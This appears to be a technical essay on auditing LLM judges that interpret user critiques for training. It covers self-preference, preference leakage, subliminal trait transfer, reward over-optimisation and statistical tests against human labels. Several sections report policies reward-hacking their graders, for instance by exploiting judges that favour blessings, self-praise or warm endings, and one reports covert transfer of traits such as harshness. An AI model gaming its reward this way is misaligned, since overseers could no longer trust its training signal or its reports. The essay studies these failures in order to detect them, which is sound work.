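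A more promising method is to have the judge choose the better answer on each of five criteria (relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity), then select the answer that wins on most of them. Yang and colleagues tried this on four models with strong self-preference, and their self-preference fell by an average of 31.5%. More than half of that improvement came from one model, LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose self-preference fell by 69.9%.

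Panels of judges can cancel out individual preferences. Zhang and colleagues trained a small network to adjust each judge's ratings towards the group's consensus. On the team's own set of questions, the adjustment narrowed the range of the judges' errors in rating themselves from between −21% and +56% to between −15% and +4%. The average correlation with human rankings rose from 0.65 to 0.81. Koyama and colleagues report that combining several judges also reduced bias in scoring captions.

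However, a panel can't remove a bias that its members share, and Zhang and colleagues warn that their method might reinforce one. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports such a bias in LLM judges, whose ratings of a model's behaviour tended to match the model's description of itself, while people's ratings of the same behaviour did not. Agreement among several interpreters is therefore weak evidence that they understood a critique, especially if they come from related models.

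### When the interpreter trains a relative

These studies mostly ask whether a judge ranks finished models fairly. Training is different because the policy can come to resemble the judge.

#### A student that writes like its judge

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) define preference leakage as a judge model overrating a student model because the judge is related to the model that wrote the student's training data. The judge and the data-writing model can be the same, one can descend from the other, or both can belong to one family. To study this, the researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, then trained separate copies of two smaller models on each set of answers. The three large models then judged these students against one another.

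The leakage score measures this by comparing a student's win rate when its own teacher is the judge with its average win rate across both judges. If GPT-4o gives its student a 60% win rate and Gemini gives that student 40%, the average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it. The score is the mean of this excess for the two students in a pair.

| Teachers and judges | Mistral student (7 billion parameters) | Qwen student (14 billion parameters) |
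|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

These are averages over two benchmarks, and the highest single score was 37.1%. The near-zero scores for GPT-4o and Llama don't prove that those judges were fair, because the measure detects only disagreement between two judges and would miss a bias that both shared.

Leakage was worse when more of the training data came from the related model, and it mainly affected subjective questions. The judges also had difficulty recognising their students' answers, which is further evidence against deliberate favouritism. In a separate comparison of student sizes, the smallest had the highest scores. Li and colleagues suggest that small models learn mostly superficial features, such as format.

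This is a direct concern when the interpreter rewrites answers. Suppose it revises the leaflet summary, and the policy learns to imitate the revision. If a model related to the interpreter then evaluates the policy, it may reward the interpreter's headings and phrasing, whether or not the summary includes the dose limit. The policy would seem to have learned from the critique, although it had mainly learned to write like the interpreter.

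#### Traits that pass through scores

A judge might also influence the policy without supplying any text. Research on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that seems unrelated to that trait, suggests this possibility. In the original experiments (Cloud et al., 2025), a model with a trait such as a fondness for some animal wrote lists of numbers, and a student model trained on those numbers acquired the trait.

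In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had the student write the numbers itself. The judge, another copy of the same Qwen model, was told to love a particular animal. For each prompt, the researchers took five of the student's lists and measured how much more probable each was for the judge under those instructions than under neutral ones. They labelled the list with the largest difference as preferred and the one with the smallest as rejected. Training on these labels made the student more likely to choose the judge's animal in a quiz, and training on reversed labels made it less likely. A second round strengthened the effect in some cases. However, the researchers chose the labels to isolate the judge's preference, which ordinary training wouldn't do.

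Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, came closer to ordinary practice. Their student models, which had 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, generated lists of numbers or invented words. A judge model with a preference for a particular animal gave each list a single score, the probability it assigned to that list, rather than a written verdict. To separate the trait from other effects of training, Kim and Choi compared each student with one whose judge preferred a different animal.

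The researchers tried 48 combinations of student, judge, type of list and pair of animals, and excluded two because the students wrote too few valid lists. In 17 of the remaining 46, the student's preferences clearly moved towards its judge's animal. This shift disappeared when the researchers removed the part of the score on which the two judges differed, so that part caused the shift.

Judges gave slightly higher scores to lists of invented words that shared letters with their animal's name, or to lists of numbers of a certain size. Reinforcing some of those lists also happened to make the animal's name more likely.

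The effects were small. Typically, the ratio between the probabilities of the two animals' names differed by about 7% between the paired students, and the answers they gave hardly changed. Judges could also pass on more worrying traits. A judge told that it loved being harsh made a Qwen student describe itself as harsher, although the student had written only made-up words or numbers. These shifts were also small, and in two of the 12 combinations with such traits, the student had moved away from the judge's trait by the end of training.

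Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from a different family than the student or was a larger model from the same family. This kind of transmission seems to need a judge nearly identical to the student. Preference leakage needs much less similarity, since Mistral and Qwen students picked up enough of GPT-4o's or Gemini's style to get more favourable scores from those models. An unrelated interpreter may therefore protect against hidden traits passing through its scores, but not against a policy that imitates its writing.

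#### Which preferences affect training

Self-preference doesn't always distort a training signal. If the interpreter raises the scores of all the policy's answers by the same amount, and training only compares those answers with one another, the increase cancels out.

A preference for familiar wording wouldn't cancel, because some of the policy's answers are more typical of it than others. This could work against critiques. Users complain when the policy's usual answer is inadequate, so the answer that fixes the problem is likely to be less typical. If the interpreter is the same model as the policy, it may slightly favour the usual summary, which omits the dose limit, over the corrected one. This is an inference from how these systems work, and the experiments above don't test it. The bonus also wouldn't cancel if training compared the policy's answers with a person's or another model's.

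An auditor could adapt the author swap to test how an interpreter reads critiques. The auditor would take two leaflet summaries that omit the dose limit, one written by the interpreter's own model and one by an unrelated model, and follow each with the same user complaint. A faithful interpreter should treat the complaint as equally serious in both cases. If the interpreter consistently gives its own model's summary a milder score or a vaguer hint across many such pairs, authorship is affecting how it interprets the complaint.

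## How training magnifies an interpreter's errors

An interpreter that agrees well with people before training can produce misleading training signals a few hundred steps later, even if it hasn't changed, because training changes the outputs it has to score. Suppose that 3% of leaflet summaries end by wishing the patient well, and that the interpreter counts users' thanks for these wishes as approval, even when the summary omits the dose limit. At first this error affects at most 3% of summaries. But if training doubles the odds of such an ending every 20 steps, about half of all summaries will have it after 100 steps.

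### Over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this affects quality. Human labels were too expensive, so a large "gold" reward model took the place of people. Smaller reward models learned from its preferences, and the researchers trained policies to raise the smaller models' scores. The gold score rose at first and then fell. In reinforcement learning it followed

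R(d) = d · (α − β log d)

where d measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and α and β depend on the smaller reward model. The term with β eventually outweighs α. Over-optimisation begins at the point where the proxy score, the one that training raises, keeps rising while the true goal gets worse.

The fall requires either errors that favour the outputs training is moving towards or noise that isn't normally distributed. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy score is true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, outputs with higher scores are still better on average, though by less than the scores suggest. When noise and quality have equal variance, each extra proxy point brings half a point of quality on average.

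More data postpones the problem only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K limits how far the policy may move. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the achievable gain by at most about 41%. These experiments, too, used a large reward model in place of people.

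### What agreement can predict

Ye and Benton asked whether a developer can tell how useful a proxy grader will be without running the training. In their set-up, an expert writes critiques of some outputs, and the grader uses them to score outputs the expert never sees. The grader is therefore an interpreter that has to extend old critiques to new cases.

Their derivation starts from the advantage, A, which is an output's score minus the average score of the policy's outputs for the same prompt. (Many training methods also divide by the spread of the scores.) Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely, approximately according to

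Δπ(y | x) ≈ η · π(y | x) · A_proxy(x, y)

where η is the size of the step. The policy's expected reward from the expert, J, is the sum of each output's probability times the expert's score for it. Putting the change in probability into that sum gives

ΔJ ≈ η · average of (R_expert · A_proxy)

The average covers the prompts and the outputs that the current policy writes for them. To first order, then, the expert's reward rises if the outputs that the proxy rates above average are, on balance, ones that the expert also rates highly. The proxy's advantages average zero for each prompt, so replacing R_expert with A_expert gives the same result. Dividing by the standard deviations then gives the advantage correlation:

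ρ = average over prompts of [average of (A_expert · A_proxy) / (σ_expert · σ_proxy)]

ρ ranges from −1 to 1. It compares outputs for the same prompt, so a grader can't get a high ρ just by recognising which prompts are easy.

Suppose the policy is equally likely to write each of four leaflet summaries.

| Summary | Expert's score | Proxy's score | Expert's advantage | Proxy's advantage | Product |
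|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: dose limit, in a sentence | 8 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| B: dose limit, in a table | 8 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| C: no dose limit, muddled | 1 | 1 | −4 | −4 | 16 |
| D: no dose limit, warm ending | 3 | 7 | −2 | 2 | −4 |

The average product is 4.5 and ρ is 0.62, both apparently good values, but most of the agreement comes from summary C, which both graders reject. With η = 0.1, the formula predicts that one step will raise the expert's average by 0.45 points. The next table shows what happens if each step multiplies a summary's probability by e^(0.1 · A_proxy) and then rescales the four probabilities to sum to 1.

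| Steps | Share of D | Proxy's average | Expert's average | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 38% | 6.1 | 5.7 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 58% | 6.6 | 5.1 | −0.89 |
| 20 | 79% | 6.8 | 4.1 | −1.00 |

Neither grader's scores have changed. Training removed the muddled summary, which both graders had agreed on, and then favoured D, which they had disputed. A high correlation between graders before training may therefore show little more than that both can recognise obvious failures.

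*Correlated Proxies* (2024) formally defines a proxy as "hackable" if a policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the starting policy. A proxy can be hackable even if it correlates with the true reward on the starting policy's behaviour.

### Two experiments with a stand-in expert

Ye and Benton tried their approach on two tasks. In the first, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote 1,000-word stories, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert. In the second, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 1,000-word plans for the first experiment in an AI alignment research project, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. The expert critiqued each output in detail and scored it out of 100. In both tasks, the proxy grader started as a copy of the policy's model.

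To find out how much improvement was possible, the researchers first trained each policy directly on the expert's scores. This took on the order of 100,000 graded outputs and raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. They call this improvement the performance gap. With the other methods, they aimed to recover as much of it as possible using fewer expert samples.

One method turned the critiques into rubrics. The researchers gave the expert model ten outputs with both graders' comments, and it wrote a rubric meant to bring the proxy's judgments closer to its own. They repeated this up to 20 times and combined the three rubrics that produced the grades closest to the expert's. They trained in blocks of 50 steps, had the expert grade about 100 fresh outputs after each block, and wrote new rubrics when the expert's average grade dropped markedly.

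Another method put examples of the expert's grading in the proxy's prompt. This mostly failed, although examples specific to each story prompt recovered about 35% of the gap. The third method fine-tuned the proxy to reproduce the expert's critiques and scores, and added new ones every few hundred steps.

| Proxy grader | Stories: gap recovered | Plans: gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| No expert feedback | 8% | 39% |
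| Rubrics | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert samples | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer; 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

Rubrics clearly helped with the stories, but on the plans they did no better than a grader with no feedback. Fine-tuning worked on both.

The written critiques mattered a great deal. The researchers trained one story grader on the expert's scores alone, using as much data as in their largest fine-tuning run. The policy over-optimised against it within 200 steps after every update, but took much longer to do so against graders trained on the full feedback. In a smaller run, a grader trained on the written feedback alone recovered about 80% of the gap, as much as one trained on both.

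The main limitation is that language models wrote all of this feedback. Their critiques are probably longer and more orderly than most people's, so the percentages may not hold for human critics. In the planning task, the expert, the grader and the policy were also all Claude models, and their similar preferences could have made the expert easier to imitate. Each method had only one or two training runs.

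### Why one check before training isn't enough

For an audit, how agreement changed during these runs matters more than the percentages. The advantage correlation fell during training, and it fell faster for graders that were easier to over-optimise against. New rubrics didn't reverse this. After 350 steps, even with fresh critiques, the prompted graders generally agreed with the expert less than the original ones had at the start. Choosing the most informative outputs for the expert to criticise didn't help either. Ye and Benton suspect that correcting a grader's judgment by changing its prompt becomes increasingly hard after optimisation.

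Each update to the grader trained on scores alone sharply raised its agreement on the policy's current outputs, but that agreement had collapsed a few hundred steps later. The grader would therefore have passed a check run just after an update.

In another test, the researchers restarted training from the original policy with graders from successive rounds of fine-tuning. On outputs close to the original policy's, all the graders agreed with the expert about equally well, so an audit confined to those outputs couldn't have distinguished them. Several hundred steps later, the graders from later rounds agreed with the expert consistently better. The second- and third-round graders recovered the whole gap, but the first-round grader, which had learned only from the original policy's outputs, did not.

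*R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) found the same with other models. Two graders had nearly equal accuracy on three standard benchmarks, at 74.1% and 74.7% on one of them. A policy trained with the first kept improving, but the same policy trained with the second collapsed even though its reward rose steadily. Gemini 3 Pro judged the explanations unsound for 59.0% of the second grader's correct choices on that benchmark, compared with 40.0% of the first's. Two graders can't establish the cause, but the result fits the explanation that policies exploit whatever a grader actually responds to.

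Better benchmark scores don't guarantee a better policy either. For one group of eight reward models in *RewardBench 2* (2025), benchmark scores ranged from 55.5 to 68.5, but the policies trained with those models all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, found cases where a less accurate judge was more useful. When GPT-OSS-20B rated each criterion from 0 to 10 instead of marking it true or false, its accuracy fell, but the policies trained with it did better in seven of eight comparisons. The finer ratings probably helped by distinguishing answers that would otherwise have tied.

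Measuring agreement on the current outputs is better, but it doesn't guarantee that training will raise the expert's reward. In Ye and Benton's later rounds with rubrics, that reward sometimes fell while the correlation was still positive. Their step-by-step estimates also predicted gains in most cases where the reward was falling. One possible reason is that a first-order formula assumes small, smooth changes, but quality can collapse suddenly when stories become incoherent or far too long. A positive correlation is therefore only a weak reason to continue training, though a low or negative one is a good reason to stop.

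### How errors spread during training

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* tracks individual grading errors through training. GPT-4o-mini graded answers to medical questions against rubrics, and before training it agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 83% of criteria. Every 25 iterations, the researchers checked the criteria on which the policy had just begun to earn credit. All three panel members rejected 39% of these new credits at the first check and 65% by the end. Errors were far more common among the new credits than among all criteria before training, where the rate was 17%, because training reinforces whatever earns credit.

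The kinds of error hardly changed. About a third of the wrongly credited answers met only part of a criterion, such as a summary that gives the minimum age but omits the dose limit when the criterion requires both. An audit before training may therefore show which errors to expect, even if it badly underestimates how common they will become.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared scores from the judge used in training with scores from a stronger judge every 20 steps. On medical questions, the score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from the training judge climbed to 72%. A training judge that was equally lenient with every answer could explain the size of the gap, but not why the two scores moved in opposite directions. *Rubric Dropout* reduced the later decline by leaving a random part of each rubric out of the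 reward at every step, which makes it harder for the policy to rely on one easily satisfied criterion.

It is hard to predict when a policy will start exploiting a judge's bias. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a judge known biases, such as a bonus for answers that praise themselves or contain a blessing. The policy began to exploit the bias in six of eight settings, starting anywhere from step 68 to step 478. In five of those six, the rewarded behaviour became at least 40% more frequent within the next 100 steps. Exploitation started earlier when the behaviour already tended to accompany good answers. That is worrying for the leaflet, because warm endings probably accompany many good summaries.

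Training doesn't always magnify errors. Two of the eight settings showed no exploitation. With a stronger medical grader, which had agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria, the panel rejected between 15% and 21% of new credits throughout training.

### When to audit again, and on whose outputs

An audit during training should use the current policy's outputs and fresh critiques of them. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that during training a reward model scores only what the current policy writes, so its accuracy on other models' outputs can be misleading. Repeating the original test on a frozen interpreter would be useless because the result would be roughly the same every time. The auditor should also oversample outputs whose scores have recently risen, because they are the most likely to contain new errors.

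The planted-bias experiments suggest checking more often than every 100 steps, and the studies above used intervals of 20 to 50. A step can change some systems much more than others, so these numbers are only a starting point. A sudden shift in the outputs is a reason to check early. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026), the average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens while a policy trained against a frozen reward.

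Frequent audits take a lot of expert time. Ye and Benton needed about 1,000 expert-graded outputs to measure the correlation cleanly, and in their experiments with prompts, most of the expert's work went into checking for over-optimisation and choosing between graders. A system like Cursor's, which can ship a new version every five hours, would need nearly 5,000 expert-graded outputs a day to audit every version. It would take less work to have people grade about 100 fresh outputs per version and run the full check when the average score drops. This would catch large failures but could miss a slow decline.

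*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar routine at Netflix. Each week, people rate about 300 newly generated explanations of film and programme recommendations. If the judge's agreement with these raters falls, its rubric is revised and a person reviews the revision.

Every update to the interpreter needs its own check. Refitting the reward to recent outputs stopped answers from growing longer, but in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026), only carefully balanced updates helped. Careless updates during training drove the reward model's accuracy towards chance and left the policy worse than one trained with a frozen reward model.

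Developers should also keep a copy of the last version of the policy that passed an audit, because Ye and Benton found over-optimisation difficult to reverse. An auditor who plans to check every version needs a statistical test designed for repeated use. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) explains that repeating an ordinary significance test until the first positive result produces too many false alarms.

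## Testing an interpreter against human labels

An auditor usually checks an interpreter by having people label a sample of critiques, then comparing their labels with the interpreter's. The simplest label records only whether a critique expresses approval. It misses most of what comparing critiques point by point would catch, but statisticians have well-tested methods for analyzing it.

### Agreement and kappa

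Percentage agreement is the share of critiques that the interpreter and a person label the same way. It is misleading when one label is rare. If 1% of messages contain praise, as in WildChat, an interpreter that never detects praise will agree with people 99% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if both sides assigned labels at random, each keeping its own proportion of approvals. The interpreter that never detects praise gets a kappa of 0.

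Neither number shows whether an interpreter more often mistakes complaints for approval or approval for complaints. Suppose people label 50 critiques as approval and 50 as complaints, and three interpreters each get 20 of the 100 wrong.

| Errors | Agreement | Kappa | Share read as approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 complaints read as approval | 80% | 0.60 | 70% |
| 20 approvals read as complaints | 80% | 0.60 | 30% |
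| 10 of each | 80% | 0.60 | 50% |

An interpreter that labels 20 complaints as approval would reward 20 bad answers, whereas the opposite mistake would penalise 20 good ones. To tell these errors apart, an auditor needs the confusion matrix, a table that counts every combination of human label and interpreter's label.

*When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) describes an audit that uses this table to locate a model's errors. People then decide whether the fault lies with the model, the written labelling instructions (the codebook) or the human label. In two applications, revising the codebook reduced the targeted errors. Some clarifications also helped other models, but others helped only the model that had made the errors.

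### Could the interpreter replace one of the readers?

No single level of agreement is good enough for every task. A kappa of 0.6 might be poor for plain complaints but excellent for sarcasm, because people often disagree about sarcasm themselves. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) therefore compares a model with individual people. Its alt-test leaves out one annotator at a time and checks whether the model matches the remaining annotators as well as the left-out person does. The test needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items that all of them have labelled.

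1. Leave out one person.
2. For each item, work out what share of the remaining people gave the same label as the model, and what share gave the same label as the left-out person.
3. Calculate how often the model's share is at least as high as the person's (ρ_model), and how often the person's is at least as high as the model's (ρ_person). Ties count for both.
4. Test whether ρ_model is significantly greater than ρ_person − ε. The allowance ε reflects the lower cost of using a model. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
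5. Repeat this for every person, with a statistical correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

In a small example, Ana, Ben and Chloe label four reactions to leaflet summaries, and the auditor leaves out Ana.

| Reaction | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Interpreter | Better match to Ben and Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You left out the dose limit" | Complaint | Complaint | Complaint | Complaint | Tie |
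| "Thanks for having a go" | Approval | Complaint | Complaint | Complaint | Interpreter |
| "It'll do, I suppose" | Complaint | Approval | Complaint | Approval | Tie |
| "Lovely, and no dose limit" | Complaint | Complaint | Complaint | Approval | Ana |

The interpreter and Ana each do at least as well as the other on three of the four reactions, so ρ_model and ρ_person are both 0.75. On 100 reactions, the allowance could let the interpreter win against Ana with equal scores like these.

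The results show why accuracy alone isn't enough to decide whether a model can replace a person. On a task with 16 categories of word association, GPT-4o matched the majority label only 38% of the time but passed, because people also disagreed a great deal. It failed on a task comparing pairs of chatbot conversations, even though it matched the majority 68% of the time. On nine of ten datasets, at least one of the six models passed with some form of prompting. The models were from 2024, so current ones may pass more often.

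An interpreter that passes overall can still be weak on one kind of judgment. In a dataset about emotional support for queer teenagers, every model passed on sensitivity, but every model failed on four of the other nine aspects. Many of the failed aspects required emotional intelligence or an understanding of context. An auditor should therefore test an interpreter separately on sarcasm, polite give-ups and plain complaints.

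#### When no group of people has read everything

The alt-test requires the same people to label every item. In many projects, people from a large pool each label a few items, and the records may not show who labelled what. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the test to such data.

Their method repeatedly draws a random sample of items, with three human labels for each. It then replaces one of the three with the model's label and compares agreement before and after. The measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works for more than two annotators:

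α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The model passes if replacing a person with the model increases disagreement by no more than 10% in at least 95% of the samples. For example, if people's alpha is 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40 and can rise by at most 0.04, so alpha must stay at or above 0.56.

Omar and colleagues applied this test to 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 95 when each used its best prompting method. About 100 items were often enough for the test. One image dataset had independently known answers, so the researchers could check the test's decisions. The test passed eight of the nine set-ups that were at least as accurate as the average person, and none of the 36 that were less accurate.

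The test favours interpreters that agree with the majority. In simulations with two groups of annotators that read critiques differently, a model that followed the larger group usually passed. An interpreter could therefore pass while misreading critiques written by a minority, even if members of that minority would have read them correctly. Omar and colleagues suggest running the test within each group, which requires at least three labels per item from that group's members.

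### When people barely agree

Both tests use people as the standard, so they become unreliable when people disagree a lot. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, make this criticism of the alt-test and say it also applies to their own results. They had models and professional annotators look for errors in translations. One model, Qwen3.5-397B, agreed more with people about which passages were free of errors than people agreed with one another. But its F1 score was only 0.15, compared with 0.10 between people, and a model can match agreement that low without being useful.

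Calderon and colleagues warn that a model can pass against weak annotators, though they expect low agreement among annotators mainly to make models fail, because the comparisons become noisy. Suppose that three readers and an interpreter all label 100 critiques by tossing coins. The interpreter and the left-out reader will match the other two readers equally well on about 75 critiques, and each will do better on about half of the rest. The average difference between them will be about 0, with a standard error of 0.05. If the allowance, ε, is 0.2, or four standard errors, the interpreter will usually pass even though no label depends on what the critiques say. Calderon and colleagues recommend reporting how well the people agreed and, if agreement is low, setting ε below 0.1 and labelling more items.

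The newer test can also pass a model that labels at random, but only when agreement among people is very low. If people's alpha is 0.10, the allowance is 0.09. Replacing one person in three with random labels lowers alpha to about 0.03, and this loss of 0.07 is within the allowance. If people's alpha is 0.30, the same replacement lowers it by about 0.20, which exceeds the allowance of 0.07. In the simulations by Omar and colleagues, a random model never passed when people's alpha was above 0.1. They recommend using the test only when people's alpha is at least 0.2.

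### Whether disagreement is the model's fault

Most of these methods count a model's disagreement with people against the model. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, argue that this is often unfair because people and models disagree about the same texts. They drew 100 texts from each of 14 published political science studies. The three researchers, 13 language models and 165 crowd workers applied the same codebooks, although each crowd worker read only 20 texts.

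In the seven studies where the researchers agreed most, their average alpha was 0.61, and agreement between the researchers and every model except the oldest ranged from 0.47 to 0.64. In the other seven, the researchers' average alpha was 0.28, and the models' agreement with them ranged from 0.29 to 0.44. Disagreement was concentrated in particular texts. In the seven studies with higher agreement, models matched a researcher's label 89% of the time when the other two researchers agreed with each other, but 66% of the time when they didn't.

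Sometimes the problem was the codebook. For one study, a clearer version raised the researchers' agreement from about 0.27 to 0.64. They had written the new version and already seen the texts, so familiarity may have helped. But most of the recent models also improved, and they had no memory of the texts. If readers can't agree whether "thanks for trying" counts as approval, an auditor should therefore fix the codebook before attributing errors to the interpreter.

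However, knowing which texts cause disagreement doesn't show whether the interpreter's errors are biased in one direction. Human readers might split evenly on whether polite thanks signals approval, while the interpreter labels every case as approval. It would then disagree with readers on the same texts where they disagree with each other, but it would still add a systematic error to the training signal.

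#### What changes when the author can be asked

Nakamura and colleagues build on the view that a text has no meaning independent of its readers. That is reasonable for their material, because they wanted to know whether speeches and articles fitted categories that political scientists had invented, and the speakers had no special authority over what counts as, say, "climate security".

An interpretation of a critique is faithful only if it matches what the critique's author meant. If three readers and an interpreter all take a polite complaint for approval, they agree with each other but are all wrong. Outside readers made this kind of mistake with the tweets in *iSarcasm*. Disagreement among readers still suggests that a critique is hard to read, but it doesn't excuse the interpreter's mistake when the author can say what they meant.

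Some critiques will stay ambiguous because nobody can reach the critic or the critic isn't sure. Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range for these cases. If 25 of 100 critiques clearly express approval, 55 clearly don't and 20 are ambiguous, approval is between 25% and 45%. If the critics then say that four of the ambiguous critiques expressed approval and 12 didn't, but can't decide about the other four, the range narrows to between 29% and 33%.

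Readers can also help by showing their uncertainty. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* points out that many rating tasks force people to choose one label even when they find several reasonable. For a critique like "hmm, not quite", a reader who can mark every reasonable reading gives an auditor more information than one who has to guess.

### Fairly accurate labels can give wrong conclusions

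Developers often use an interpreter's labels to make comparisons, such as whether users in one country are happier than users in another. Small errors in the labels can badly distort these comparisons. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often this happens in social science. They used 18 models to produce 13 million labels for 37 tasks, then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts. One hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they checked whether the models' labels led to the same conclusion as the human labels.

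GPT-4o's labels showed a significant difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it in 32% of cases and reversed it in 4%. The overall risk, 31%, is the average of the error rates for these two kinds of case. For the smallest models the risk was about 50%, almost as bad as labelling at random (53%).

High accuracy didn't prevent wrong conclusions. On one task, a model had an F1 score of 0.93 and a risk of 50%. Passing the alt-test didn't guarantee sound conclusions either. Baumann and colleagues removed texts whose annotators disagreed, so ambiguous texts probably don't explain most of the errors. They also found no significant link between people's agreement on a task and the models' risk. This is evidence that models also go wrong where people don't, but many of the tasks had only one annotator,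 so nobody could identify the difficult texts in them.

The rates partly reflect a strict definition of error. A result just inside the significance threshold counts as contradicting one just outside it, and conclusions near that threshold were the least reliable. The models are also older than those available in late 2026. But errors were common even when differences were large, and increasing Llama models from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters lowered the risk by only five percentage points.

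Choosing between interpreters after seeing the results makes false positives more likely. When there was no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant one 94.4% of the time. An auditor should therefore fix the interpreter's model and prompt before making comparisons, and report every combination tried.

### Two groups that are equally satisfied

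An interpreter's errors can make two groups seem to differ in how often they approve when they don't. Suppose a chatbot serves a blunt group of users and a polite group, and 28.6% of critiques in each group express approval. The interpreter correctly recognises 80% of approvals in both groups. But it misreads 10% of the blunt group's non-approvals as approval, and 25% of the polite group's, because polite users say thanks even when they are disappointed.

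The share that it reads as approval is the approvals it catches plus the non-approvals it misreads:

Blunt group: 0.286 × 0.80 + 0.714 × 0.10 = 30.0%

Polite group: 0.286 × 0.80 + 0.714 × 0.25 = 40.7%

The polite group seems much happier, at 41% compared with 30% for the blunt group. A developer might conclude that the chatbot already serves the polite group well and work on the blunt group's complaints instead.

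#### Recovering the true rate

The standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, reverses this calculation. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here p is the share that the interpreter reads as approval, q₁ is the share of true approvals it recognises (its sensitivity), and q₀ is the share of non-approvals it recognises (its specificity). For the two groups:

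Blunt group: (0.300 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.200 / 0.70 = 28.6%

Polite group: (0.407 + 0.75 − 1) / (0.75 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.157 / 0.55 = 28.6% (with unrounded figures)

The false gap disappears only because the correction uses each group's own error rates. If an auditor used the average misreading rate of 17.5% for both groups, the formula would give 20% for the blunt group and 37% for the polite one. That 17-point gap is larger than the uncorrected gap of 11 points.

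Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that this danger is general. The denominator, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose labels carry no information. Dividing by it magnifies any mismatch between the error rates an auditor uses and the true ones. When Fiedler compared two models' answers to biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.09 for one model and 0.38 for the other. Applying the same correction to both models gave a confident but wrong result about which was more accurate. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each group, and the difference between groups, before trusting a corrected comparison.

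### How many human labels it takes

In practice, an auditor has to estimate the interpreter's error rates from critiques that people have labelled. The standard formula uses these labels only to test the interpreter, which is inefficient because a random sample of human labels also gives a direct estimate of how many critiques express approval.

Prediction-powered inference uses both kinds of information. It starts with the interpreter's approval rate for all the critiques and subtracts its average error on the labelled sample. In the polite group, the interpreter reports 40.7%, and in the sample its rate is about 12.1 points above the human rate, so the corrected figure is 28.6%. An improved version, PPI++, adjusts how heavily to rely on the interpreter:

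θ = (human rate in the sample) + λ · (interpreter's rate elsewhere − interpreter's rate in the sample)

Setting λ = 0 removes the interpreter's influence, and setting λ = 1 gives ordinary prediction-powered inference. In the example, the best λ is about 0.68 for the blunt group and 0.47 for the polite group, where the interpreter is less reliable.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the precision of each method and proves that prediction-powered inference is always more precise than the standard formula in large samples. Its equations give the number of human labels needed to estimate approval to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. These numbers assume that the interpreter has read enough critiques that chance barely affects its own totals.

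| Method | Labels for the blunt group | Labels for the polite group |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 310 | 310 |
| Standard formula | 350 | 910 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 200 | 340 |
| PPI++ | 160 | 230 |

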